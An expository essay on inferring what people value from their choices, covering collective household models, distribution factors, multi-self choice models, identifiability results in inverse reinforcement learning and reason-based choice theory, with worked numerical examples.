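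The proof for shared goods uses the mixing ambiguity. Suppose we subtract a tenth of Boris's utility from Alma's, and a tenth of Alma's from his. If μ was 0.4, raising it to about 0.42 offsets the change, and the couple buys exactly what it bought before. The new utilities also look normal as long as both people like every good, since Alma still likes the garden and the heating, but to a different degree.

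This matters for policy because it can hide which parent a reform helps. Suppose the government subsidises schooling and recovers the cost by taxing the household. Both parents care about schooling, and the household spends 20% of its budget on it. *Supplement to "The Micro Economics of Efficient Group Behavior"* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2009) shows who gains if the weights are fixed and the utilities have a simple logarithmic form. In the simplest case, a parent gains if they would spend more than 20% on schooling when deciding alone, and loses if they would spend less. With a μ of 0.5, Alma's preferred share could be 30% and Boris's 10%, or the other way round. Household spending would be the same either way, but the reform would help Alma in the first case and Boris in the second.

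### Goods that only one member uses

The remedy is an exclusion restriction, which assumes that each member consumes something the other doesn't, such as their own clothes or free time. If the members share all the other goods, the household's spending generally reveals how each of them ranks all possible purchases. It also reveals the weights once we fix a scale for each utility.

Exclusive goods help because they rule out mixing one member's utility into another's. If we subtract a tenth of Boris's utility from Alma's, she now dislikes his new shoes, which contradicts the assumption that his clothes don't matter to her. Adding a tenth contradicts it too, because she then likes them.

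One exception is a household with fixed weights. It behaves like a single consumer, and its purchases of exclusive goods can't show how much each member cares about the goods they share. Suppose μ is always 0.5. We can then take some of the enjoyment that heating gives Alma and credit it to Boris without changing the weighted sum. If μ is instead sometimes 0.4 and sometimes 0.6, the same change raises the weighted sum when μ is 0.4 and lowers it when μ is 0.6, so the model would predict different purchases.

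Couples don't seem to behave like a single consumer maximising one utility function. For such a consumer, the effect of the price of tea on purchases of bread must equal the effect of the price of bread on purchases of tea, after an adjustment for income. Chiappori and Ekeland's 2011 review reports that several studies strongly reject this symmetry for families, but not for people living alone. Couples do satisfy the weaker condition that the collective model implies for two decision-makers. These results favour the collective model, which relies on the weights varying.

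### A change in the law

Prices and income can change the weights, but they also change what the household can afford, so an observer has to tell the two effects apart. It is easier to use a *distribution factor*, a variable that affects the household's behaviour only by shifting influence between its members. The standard example is divorce law, since a law that would leave Alma better off after a divorce may give her more influence in the marriage, even if the couple never separates.

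Suppose that only Alma cares about her climbing trips and only Boris cares about his guitar lessons. If each decided alone, Alma would spend a share a of the budget on climbing and Boris would spend a share b on guitar lessons, whatever the prices. (This follows if each utility is a sum of logarithms with weights that sum to one.) Together, the household spends a share μa of its budget on climbing and (1 − μ)b on guitar lessons. Under the old law, it spends 0.20 on climbing and 0.24 on guitar lessons. Under a new law, it spends 0.30 and 0.16.

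The old law alone gives two equations with three unknowns. If μ is 0.4, then a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, but μ could also be 0.5, with a at 0.4 and b at 0.48. Any μ from 0.2 to 0.76 fits, because the only other constraint is that neither person would spend more than the whole budget on a hobby.

The new law adds two equations but only one unknown, the new μ. Because μ is the climbing share divided by a, and 1 − μ is the guitar share divided by b, we have

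0.20/a + 0.24/b = 1 (old law)

0.30/a + 0.16/b = 1 (new law)

The only solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. So μ was 0.20/0.5 = 0.4 under the old law and is 0.30/0.5 = 0.6 under the new one.

On a graph with spending on climbing on one axis and spending on guitar lessons on the other, the household's budget always lies on the straight line between the budget Alma would choose alone and the one Boris would choose alone, and μ determines its position between them. Two observations determine the line but not its endpoints. Exclusivity determines the endpoints, because Alma's budget must be where spending on guitar lessons reaches zero, and Boris's must be where spending on climbing reaches zero.

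We can now also learn how much each person cares about the things they both use. Suppose the household spends 18% on food under the old law and 22% under the new one. If Alma would spend a share c on food and Boris a share d, then 0.4c + 0.6d = 0.18 and 0.6c + 0.4d = 0.22. Solving these equations gives c = 0.3 and d = 0.1, and we don't need to see who ate what.

| | Climbing | Guitar lessons | Food | Housing |
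|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alma deciding alone | 50% | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| Boris deciding alone | 0% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Old law (μ = 0.4) | 20% | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| New law (μ = 0.6) | 30% | 16% | 22% | 32% |

The weights of 0.4 and 0.6 still depend on the convention that each person's coefficients sum to one. If we doubled Alma's utility numbers, her weights would be 0.25 and about 0.43. But the ratio of her weight to Boris's rises by a factor of 2.25 under both conventions, from 2/3 to 3/2 under the original one and from 1/3 to 3/4 after the doubling.

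### Who gets the money

If a couple's choices are efficient and each member consumes only their own food, clothes and free time, the couple behaves as if it first divided its income and then each member spent their part as they liked. Economists call this division a *sharing rule*. It is more convenient than a Pareto weight because it is measured in euros and doesn't depend on how we scale the utilities.

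Free time can serve as the exclusive good. Suppose an extra €100 a week of household income leads Alma to take 1 more hour off work and Boris 0.8 more hours. A new divorce law leads her to take 0.5 more hours off and him 0.6 fewer, while wages stay the same. Alma's hours then depend only on the money she receives, so if responses are proportional, the law must have given her half as much as the extra €100 did. It must also have cost Boris three quarters of what he got from the €100. If r is Alma's part of the €100, then

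0.5r = 0.75(100 − r),

which gives r = 60. So Alma received €60 of the extra money and Boris €40, and the law moved €30 a week from him to her.

This method shows how each member's share of the money changes, but not how large it is. Suppose Alma gets €400 a week in one account. In another, she gets €380 and Boris gets €20 more than before, but she is assumed to need €20 less food to be equally satisfied, and he is assumed to need €20 more. Both accounts predict the same working hours and total spending. With more goods, the unknown amount shifted between them can also depend on the prices of the goods that both members buy.

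Chiappori and Ekeland call this remaining ambiguity irrelevant to welfare. Each member reaches the same level of satisfaction in both accounts, so a reform that helps Alma in one also helps her in the other. That is enough for many policy questions, but it doesn't settle whether Alma gets less than half the money.

The example with climbing and guitar lessons appears to avoid this problem because it uses a logarithmic formula. Under that formula, μ would equal Alma's share of the money if the couple consumed everything separately, but the formula doesn't allow for the minimum amount of food a person needs. Chiappori and Ekeland warn against relying on a formula in this way. In their example, a model of working hours seems to determine every parameter, although many other models would produce exactly the same behaviour.

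### Evidence that influence matters

Several studies have looked at variables that might shift influence within a household. Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix used American divorce laws and the ratio of men to women in a person's age group, race and state. When these conditions favoured women, women worked less and men worked more, as expected if wives received more of the household's money. Oreffice found that the legalisation of abortion had a significant effect on influence within couples, and Rubalcava and Thomas found the same for benefits for single parents.

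Duflo studied South Africa's extension of its state pension to a large part of the black population that it had previously excluded, and found that the effect on children's health depended heavily on whether a woman or a man received the money. In Indonesia, Thomas, Contreras and Frankenberg found that children's health depended on how much wealth each spouse had brought to the marriage, but only in areas where spouses kept control of what they had brought. Richer brides may well have different tastes, but if those tastes explained the result, we would expect to see it in the other areas too.

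These findings are hard to reconcile with a household that has a single fixed utility function, because such a household would behave the same whichever member received a pension. It is harder to show that a variable affects only a member's influence. A woman who expects to keep half the house after a divorce needs less savings of her own, so she may work less even if her influence hasn't changed. Legal abortion affects people's plans for children, and therefore what they want from a job.

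If a law changes tastes, the method can give completely wrong answers. The couple would have spent the same amounts on climbing and guitar lessons if μ had stayed at 0.4 while the share Alma prefers to spend on climbing rose from 0.5 to 0.75 and the share Boris prefers to spend on guitar lessons fell from 0.4 to 0.27.

A second distribution factor offers a partial check on the assumptions. Both factors must act only through μ, so they should change the climbing and guitar shares in the same ratio. The divorce law raised the climbing share by 10 points and lowered the guitar share by 8. If paying a benefit to Alma instead of Boris raises the climbing share by 5 points, it should lower the guitar share by 4. If it doesn't, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations and Distribution Factors* develops a general test of efficiency that doesn't require price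 variation, and gives conditions for recovering the sharing rule without such variation.

### When couples are inefficient or care about each other

Efficiency is a strong assumption even for people who know each other well. Suppose Alma and Boris keep separate bank accounts and each decides how much to pay towards the heating. Each considers only their own comfort, so they spend too little, and both would be happier if they agreed to pay more. An economist who assumes efficiency would wrongly conclude that they spend little because they don't care much about heating, rather than because they failed to cooperate.

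Spending data may not reveal the mistake of treating a couple as efficient when they pay for shared goods separately. Chiappori and Ekeland's review cites work by Lechene and Preston on such couples. Their spending departs from a single consumer's in a similar way to an efficient couple's, and the patterns can be more complicated only if there are several shared goods. So when couples pass the test for two decision-makers, the result supports the collective model but doesn't rule out separate payment.

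Exclusivity is also an assumption that we can't confirm from total spending. Alma may enjoy hearing Boris play. If she would spend 4% of the budget on his guitar lessons and 45% on climbing, her preferred budget is still on the same line, but her weights become 0.44 and 0.67 instead of 0.4 and 0.6. Free time raises the same problem, since many people also enjoy their partner's time off. Chiappori and Ekeland show that we can allow for this if each person has some other exclusive good, such as clothing.

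Affection creates a different problem. Suppose Alma and Boris have equal influence, but Alma values Boris's satisfaction half as much as her own. The couple then maximises

0.5 × (U(Alma) + 0.5 × U(Boris)) + 0.5 × U(Boris) = 0.5 × U(Alma) + 0.75 × U(Boris).

If we rescale these weights to sum to one, Alma's is 0.4. Her weight was the same in the example under the old law, where we might have taken it as a sign that she had little power. The collective model allows for caring of this kind, but Chiappori and Ekeland don't try to separate it from influence.

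### Several values in one person

We might be able to treat one person's values like the members of a household. Efficiency and sustainability would replace Alma and Boris, and we would look for goods that serve only one of these values and for events that change only the person's weights on the values.

A driver with steady priorities would be like a household with fixed weights, which is the case where the method fails. Fixed weights are less of a problem if no good serves both values, as in the additive theorem. The method therefore reveals less about people who trade their values off more consistently. Some evidence suggests that many people are close to the fixed-weight case. People living alone passed the symmetry test, and most of the students who divided money at different prices chose nearly consistently.

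Some economists have therefore looked for inconsistencies in people's choices and explained them by modelling one person as several "selves". Borah and Garg (2020), in *Torn between want and should*, model a conflict between what a person wants to do and what they think they should do. de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, treat each self as a criterion for ranking the options, such as how close a flat is to work or how good the local schools are. Their model is meant to explain two well-known effects. People are more likely to choose an option if it becomes a compromise between two extremes, or if someone adds an alternative that is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its rival.

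In their model, the two selves bargain. Each self gives an option one point for every other option it ranks lower, and the option whose lower score is highest wins. Suppose one self ranks flats by distance to work and the other by schools. Flat X is closest to work but has the worst schools, flat Z has the best schools but is furthest away, and flat Y is second on both. X scores 2 for distance and 0 for schools, Z scores 0 and 2, and Y scores 1 and 1. Y wins because its lower score is 1, while the others' is 0. If X and Y are the only options, they tie.

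Pairwise choices are much less informative here than choices among three options. A tie between two flats shows only that the selves disagree about them. All three pairs of flats end in ties, which would happen whether X, Y or Z were the compromise. The choice of Y from all three flats shows that Y is the compromise. de Clippel and Eliaz prove that choices from all possible sets of options reveal both rankings almost completely, but not which ranking belongs to which self. If both selves prefer every option in one group to every option in another, we also can't match a self's ranking within the first group to its ranking within the second.

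This result recovers only part of what the two selves value, and it assumes that they always have equal weight. The rankings don't show how much better one option is than another, so the model would choose an option with scores of (2, 2) as a compromise between (100, 1) and (1, 100). De Clippel and Eliaz acknowledge that real people might not. They also expect that if the weights could differ and we had to infer them too, the same choices might fit a wide variety of preferences.

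The number of selves is another problem, because economists can count the adults in a household but have no comparable way to count a person's values. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that these models typically have no testable implications unless we limit the number of selves, even if we know exactly how the selves combine their preferences. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2012), shows that under an additional assumption, a model generally needs at most five selves for every "mistake", the paper's term for a certain kind of inconsistency.

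Goods that serve only one value are hard to find. Our driver might pay for a carbon offset, which reduces the harm done by the fuel but doesn't make the trip faster, or pay a toll for a lane that is faster but uses the same amount of fuel. Spending on offsets and tolls could then serve the same purpose as spending on guitar lessons and climbing. But the driver may buy offsets partly to impress colleagues, or use the fast lane partly because it is less stressful. We can at least see which member of a couple wears the shoes, but a single person's purchases all go to the same person, so we can tell which value each one serves only from their reasons for buying it.

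Events that change the weights without changing the content are even harder to find. If the driver's employer starts to penalise lateness, the driver will choose faster routes, but each minute saved also does more good, so the content has changed. The birth of a child changes both what money and free time can do for a person and how much they matter. A news report about the climate may remind the driver of a concern they already had, or teach them something new about fuel.

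An instruction may come closer to changing only how someone trades values off. Suppose a delivery company tells its drivers to prioritize saving fuel one month and speed the next. This doesn't change how long a route takes or how much fuel it uses, and there is no obvious reason it should change which routes a driver considers wasteful. We could then learn what the driver values from how their choices change, although the weights would be the company's. We could also use the check for distribution factors, because two instructions that change only the balance between speed and fuel should move spending on offsets and tolls along the same line.

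Efficiency may fail within a person too. Someone who looks at their phone until two in the morning may get neither rest nor much pleasure from it, and may agree the next day that going to bed would have been better in every respect. An observer who assumes efficiency has to explain this by adding another value, such as a love of distraction. With enough added values, the model can fit almost any behaviour.

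## Inferring a reward function from behaviour over time

Many choices affect which options a person has later and how good those options are. Staying up with a phone until two in the morning, for example, affects the next day. In most of the earlier examples, nothing further happened once the driver had picked a route or the student had divided the tokens. When a choice does have later effects, an observer has to work out how much of the action's appeal lies in the action itself and how much in what it leads to.

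*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that searches for a *reward function* that would explain observed behaviour. A reward function gives the worth of each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. Engineers have used the inverse method for self-driving cars because even a helpful driver would struggle to write down everything that makes driving good. If engineers can find the driver's reward function, they can also predict what the driver would do on a new kind of road, where a record of past behaviour may be of little use.

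### Why a constant reward always fits

The standard model has a set of *states* and a set of *actions*. Each action leads to a new state with some probability. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts, so one point tomorrow is worth γ points today and one point the day after is worth γ². A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy gives the agent the most discounted reward on average.

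Nora, for example, is either rested or tired each evening, and either goes to bed early or stays up with her phone. She is rested the next evening if she goes to bed early and tired if she stays up. An observer who knows this and sees what she does wants to find her reward function.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 how little this may reveal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem for rewards that depend only on the state. If R is the column of rewards, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

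(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_a is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states after action a, P_π is the matrix of those probabilities when the agent takes the policy's actions, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state to an agent who follows the policy. So the condition means the agent could not expect to reach a more valuable state by taking a different action.

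If every state has the same reward, every state also has the same long-run value, so all actions are equally good. The left side is then zero and every policy passes the test, which means a constant reward fits any behaviour.

Many other reward functions usually fit the behaviour too. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y also has a smaller reward, which the agent collects whenever a shortest path to x passes through y. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, while preferring functions that are zero in most states. This is a sensible way to choose among functions that fit, but it adds no evidence about which one the agent actually has.

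### One free number for each state

A perfectly optimal agent shows only which action is best. As in the Bradley–Terry model, an agent who wavers reveals more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of the policy, which measures how unpredictable the agent's choices are. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. The probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s is proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. (1/λ corresponds to the scale parameter in choice surveys, and Cao and colleagues assume that λ is known.)

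Suppose the observer knows the policy, the discount factor and all the transition probabilities exactly. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward functions that fit are those of the form

reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, E is an average over the possible next states, and v can be any function that gives each state a number.

The term λ log π(a|s) reflects how often the agent takes the action. If the agent did not care about the future, this term would give the reward up to a constant in each state. The term v(s) is the value of the current state, counting everything the agent expects from then on. The last term subtracts the part of an action's appeal that comes from the state it leads to. If the agent takes two actions equally often in the same state, the one that leads to a better state must have the lower immediate reward.

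The observer can choose v freely, and each choice gives exactly one reward function. With n states and k actions, the observer has n × k rewards to find. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state.

Suppose Nora stays up half the time, whether she is rested or tired, and that γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The table below shows the rewards for two values of v, with 0.69 added to every reward to cancel log 0.5. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change her choices.

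| State and action | Indifferent Nora (v = 0 in both states) | Torn Nora (v = 2 if rested, 0 if tired) |
|---|---|---|
| Rested, goes to bed | 0 | 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Rested, stays up | 0 | 2 − 0.9 × 0 = 2.0 |
| Tired, goes to bed | 0 | 0 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.8 |
| Tired, stays up | 0 | 0 − 0.9 × 0 = 0 |

Indifferent Nora doesn't care about sleep or her phone, so she stays up half the time. Torn Nora gets 1.8 points more from her phone than from an early night, but being rested the next evening is worth 2 points more than being tired. Two points tomorrow are worth 1.8 today, so the gain and loss cancel out and she also stays up half the time. Nora's choices therefore leave open what she values, and not just the units, since she could have two conflicting values or none. Cao and colleagues note that many methods tacitly assume a constant v, which amounts to treating the agent as short-sighted.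 Using such a method here, we would infer that Nora is indifferent.

We can narrow down the reward function with an exclusion restriction, such as assuming that rewards depend only on the state. Nora then gets nothing from the phone itself, and her even split means that being rested is worth nothing to her either. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions under which this assumption fixes the reward up to a constant. But the assumption is strong, because if Nora stayed up 69% of the time, we would have to conclude that she likes being tired.

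### A second discount factor or a second environment

We can find out which account is right by observing someone who has the same reward function but discounts the future differently. Omar is less patient than Nora, with a discount factor of 0.5. If they are both indifferent, he also stays up half the time. If they are both torn, being rested tomorrow is worth only 1 point to him today, so the phone is worth 0.8 points more and he stays up 69% of the time.

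We can also work backwards from Nora's and Omar's choices. Let d be the value of being rested instead of tired, which is the same for both because each behaves the same way in both states. Nora's even split means the phone's immediate advantage over bed is 0.9d. Omar's 69% means it is 0.5d + 0.8. Setting these equal gives d = 2 and an advantage of 1.8.

A change in the environment can also show whether Nora is indifferent or torn. Suppose she can sleep late on holiday, so staying up leaves her tired only half the time. If she is indifferent, she still splits her evenings evenly, but if she is torn, she now stays up 71% of the time.

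Cao and colleagues prove that two such observations fix the reward up to a constant if the discount factors or environments differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "enough" into something one can calculate. Write T¹ₐ and T²ₐ for the transition matrices of action a in the two environments. Place I − γ₁T¹ₐ next to I − γ₂T²ₐ, do the same for every action, and stack the results. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank

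2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. The rank counts the independent equations. The unknowns are the values of all the states to each of the two agents, which makes 2|S|. One unknown always remains, because adding a constant to every reward changes no choice. Nora's problem has two states and so needs a rank of 3. Both Omar and the holiday provide it.

Simulations support the theory. Cao and colleagues generated a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions, and tried to recover the reward from six starting points. When they used only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, the rewards they found reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. Adding the policy for a factor of 0.25 let them recover the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and found the required rank of 35 every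 time. They also recovered the rewards in a grid of 100 squares by varying how often the agent's moves went wrong. The simulated agents followed the model exactly, so these tests check the mathematics, not whether people behave this way.

The condition also fails in many realistic problems. Suppose the weather affects how Nora feels. We could add 5 points to her reward for every rainy evening without changing anything she does, because she can't make it rain. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, the full reward function is never identifiable, however many agents we observe. One of their examples is a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls by chance. With 400 states, the condition requires the matrix to have a rank of 799, but its rank is only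 552.

In practice, it is also hard to find two situations that differ only in the way the method requires. Nora may enjoy her phone more on holiday, and Omar may never have liked it much. The studies of divorce law in the previous section needed a similar assumption, that the law changed partners' influence within couples but not their tastes.

### Letting the observer design the environment

Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments. They assume a perfectly optimal agent whose rewards depend only on the state. They accept that no experiment can fix the zero point and unit of the rewards, or rule out a constant reward, since an agent with a constant reward is indifferent and may happen to behave like any other agent.

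If the observer can make any action lead to any state, they can find the best state with a kind of knockout tournament. The observer pairs up the states and gives the agent a choice between staying in one and moving to the other. A single environment can contain all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state. The observer then offers the agent a choice between staying in some other state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best state, the other state's reward is 30% of the way from worst to best. The observer finds the chance that makes the agent indifferent by raising or lowering it after each experiment, and can do this for all the remaining states at once. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough.

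Nobody has this much control over a person's life, so Amin and Singh also tried a weaker version in which the observer can only put up walls in a maze. In a simulated maze of 100 squares, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. A program chose each new layout to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 layouts, its largest error for any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked layouts at random. With a single layout, even the best of many attempts had an error above 5.

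### From the total reward to values and weights

Even a perfect answer to all these questions gives only the total reward for each action in each state. If we know that the phone is worth 1.8 points more to Nora than an early night, we still don't know whether she enjoys the videos, wants to talk to her friends or is putting off thinking about work. The total reward has the same role as the driver's total score for a route, and all the rescaling and mixing from the first section still applies to it.

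Dividing the total requires *features*, measured quantities that the observer chooses in advance. Rolland and colleagues consider rewards of the form

reward(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + … + w_d f_d(s, a),

where the f's are d known features and the w's are the weights to find. They add the features to the stacked matrix as extra columns, with extra rows to link them to the rest. The weights are exactly identifiable if the enlarged matrix has rank 2|S| + d. (If some combination of the features is constant, the best possible rank is one lower, and the reward is identifiable only up to a constant.)

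In the investment model, the firm's reward depends on three features: its sales, the capital it has left after depreciation, and its new investment. With these features, the matrix has a rank of 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, so the observer can now recover the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 despite the random changes in productivity. Features help because they rule out most of the reward functions that would otherwise fit, including arbitrary bonuses for years of high productivity.

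But the weights depend on the features. Suppose an analyst replaces capital after depreciation with next year's capital, which is the same figure plus new investment. The firm's reward stays the same if the weights become 1, 1 and −2. The two sets of features can produce the same rewards, so the rank is still 803 and, by the theorem, the new weights are also exactly identifiable. One analyst will report that a unit of investment costs the firm 1, and the other that it costs 2. The sales feature also depends on a curve, since output grows less than proportionally with capital, and Rolland and colleagues fixed the curve's shape in advance.

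Firms' published accounts give some reason to choose one set of features over another, but there is no similar record of how much rest, friendship and distraction Nora gets from her evenings.

### Goals or mistakes?

So far, the observer has known how Nora turns her rewards into behaviour. She discounts future rewards at a constant rate and makes only random errors. But if she says every morning that she should have gone to bed earlier, her late nights may be a systematic mistake.

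In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the observer knows how the agent plans. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is a function that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skills and biases. The observer knows the policy perfectly and wants to find the pair (p, R) that produced it.

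Any reward function fits the observed policy, because some planner would turn it into that policy. Observing more environments doesn't help, because an unrestricted planner can go wrong differently in each. We learned about Nora's rewards from a second environment only because we assumed that she planned in the same sensible way in both.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and then construct three absurd pairs that are very simple by this measure:

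- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed policy whatever the rewards are.
- The person gets 1 point for whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person loses 1 point for whatever they in fact do, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The policy can be worked out from any pair that fits the behaviour, so no such pair can have a description much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each absurd pair needs only that description and a few extra lines of code, so the absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit.

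Another problem is that we can reverse the signs of the rewards without changing the behaviour. In a sensible account of Nora, she wants to be rested but plans badly. If we multiply all her rewards by −1, and the planner multiplies them by −1 again before using them, her behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. So we can't use simplicity to tell whether she wants to be rested and often fails, or wants to be exhausted and is very bad at achieving it.

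The last part of the argument is less certain, because Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a sensible account is much more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to say, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for a box of chocolates, and why the effect is smaller for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and the same person judges it differently on different occasions, so describing Nora's biases requires many decisions that her behaviour doesn't settle. These points make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. The problem with signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, however, because it arises in any language that can reverse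 a sign with little code.

### Assumptions about how people plan

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few would let an observer learn the rest from data.

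We could assume that a choice made in advance shows what a person wants better than one made in the moment. If Nora sets her phone at noon to lock itself at eleven that night, but then gets round the lock and stays up late, we would count the late night as a lapse. Someone who saw the same behaviour but made the opposite assumption would conclude that she really wanted to stay up, and that setting the lock was the mistake.

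Other researchers build findings from psychology into the planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review several attempts. Evans and colleagues modelled people who discount hyperbolically, so they are impatient about tonight but patient about next week. Singh and colleagues allowed for different attitudes to risk. Chan and colleagues tested many models of human biases and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, though these shrink as the model becomes more accurate. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, in a separate step from the reward, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

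Chan and colleagues' result is the most encouraging because it suggests that a roughly correct planner may be good enough. Psychologists can measure how steeply people discount, which is evidence the absurd pairs don't account for. But their measurements can't show whether steep discounting is an error or a sincere preference for the present. An observer who corrects for steep discounting when inferring what Nora really wants has made a normative assumption.

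### When the remaining ambiguity does no harm

Skalse and Abate judge whether ambiguity about the reward function matters by what the observer will use it for. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions that would produce the same behaviour would also give the same result in that use.

The ambiguity about Nora is harmless if someone wants to plan her evenings as they are now. Indifferent Nora has no reason to prefer one routine to another. Torn Nora gains 1.8 points from each late night and loses 1.8 points, after discounting, the next day, so every routine is equally good for her too. But the ambiguity matters if the purpose is to report how much she cares about rest. It also matters for reporting the weights on her values, unless the features are fixed.

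Skalse and Abate prove that, for agents whose choices vary in the way Cao and colleagues assume, the remaining ambiguity about the reward function never affects the ranking of policies in the environment where the observer saw the behaviour. If the agents are perfectly optimal, the observer can work out the best policy but generally can't rank the others.

These guarantees no longer hold if the environment or the discount factor changes even slightly. In a third account of Nora, suppose being rested is worth 1,000 points to her and the phone is worth 900 points more than an early night. The two still cancel out after discounting. But if staying up left her tired on 99% of occasions instead of always, the phone would be ahead by 9 points and she would stay up practically every night, while indifferent Nora would not change. This is a worst case, and the risk is smaller if an observer can rule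 out such large rewards.

Rolland and colleagues give a test for when observing behaviour in more than one environment is enough to predict behaviour in another. If observing an agent in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further, every reward that fits the old observations leads to the right policy there. In a simulated grid with wind, the reward was never identifiable, because the agent can't affect the wind. But after observing agents under four different wind patterns, Rolland and colleagues could find the best policy for a new one. In the investment model, observing firms in two fairly calm environments was enough to predict investment in a much more turbulent one.

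Skalse and Abate apply the same approach to wrong models of behaviour, asking which errors in the observer's model still leave the inferred reward good enough. One of their models is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of an action depends on how good the action would be if the agent acted optimally afterwards.

| The observer's model | What the inferred reward has to get right | Errors in the model that do no harm |
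|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | The best policy | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| Boltzmann rationality | The ranking of all policies | A wrong amount of randomness |
| Reward plus entropy, as in Cao and colleagues | The ranking of all policies | A wrong λ |
| Perfect optimality | The best policy or the ranking | None |

The top row allows for any pattern of mistakes, even frequent ones, as long as the person does the best thing more often than anything else. But if going to bed is best for Nora and she stays up 70% of the time, the model gets her preference backwards.

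All of these models can infer the wrong rewards if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor. Suppose an observer knows that being rested the next day is worth 2 points to Nora, and sees her split her evenings evenly between staying up on her phone and going to bed early. If her discount factor is really 0.5, the phone must be worth 1 point more than an early night on the evening itself. An observer who assumes 0.9 will put that advantage at 1.8 points. Anyone who then uses the 1.8 figure with her true discount factor will advise her to stay up every night, although early nights are just as good for her.

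## Which features of an option are a person's reasons

Rolland and colleagues could recover a firm's weights exactly, but only after deciding that the firm cared about sales, capital and investment. In most of the other cases too, somebody listed the values before looking at the choices. In ordinary life, that list is often what we most want to know. If a friend turns down a job at a bank to become a teacher and we ask why, "I preferred it" doesn't tell us much about what they value.

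In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, the choice theorists Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2013) treat two things as unknown: which features of an option are a person's reasons, and how the person weighs those features.

### Motivating properties and a weighing relation

A *property* in their theory is something that is true or false of each option, such as "this cake is healthy". Only some properties motivate a person at any one time, and these are the person's *motivating properties*. A *weighing relation* ranks combinations of properties. If M is the set of motivating properties, the person likes option x at least as much as option y exactly when

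{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has},

where ≥ stands for the weighing relation. Properties outside M make no difference. The properties are a very simple kind of value content, since each option either has them or doesn't, and the weighing relation is the aggregation.

In an example from Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, a person chooses among four cakes, each of which is either sweet or not and either healthy or not. Call her Pia. Her weighing relation is

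{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { },

where { } means neither property. If both properties motivate her, she ranks the cakes in this order. If only sweetness does, she is indifferent between the two sweet cakes and prefers either of them to the other two. If neither property motivates her, any cake will do. A single weighing relation therefore produces a different ranking for each set of motivating properties.

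Dietrich and List assume two axioms:

1. If two options have the same motivating properties, the person is indifferent between them.
2. If more properties start to motivate the person, but neither of two options has any of the new ones, the preference between those two options stays the same.

They prove that a person's preferences satisfy both axioms, whatever motivates the person at the time, if and only if one weighing relation produces them all. (The theorem also assumes that if two sets of properties could each motivate the person, so could the set of properties they have in common.)

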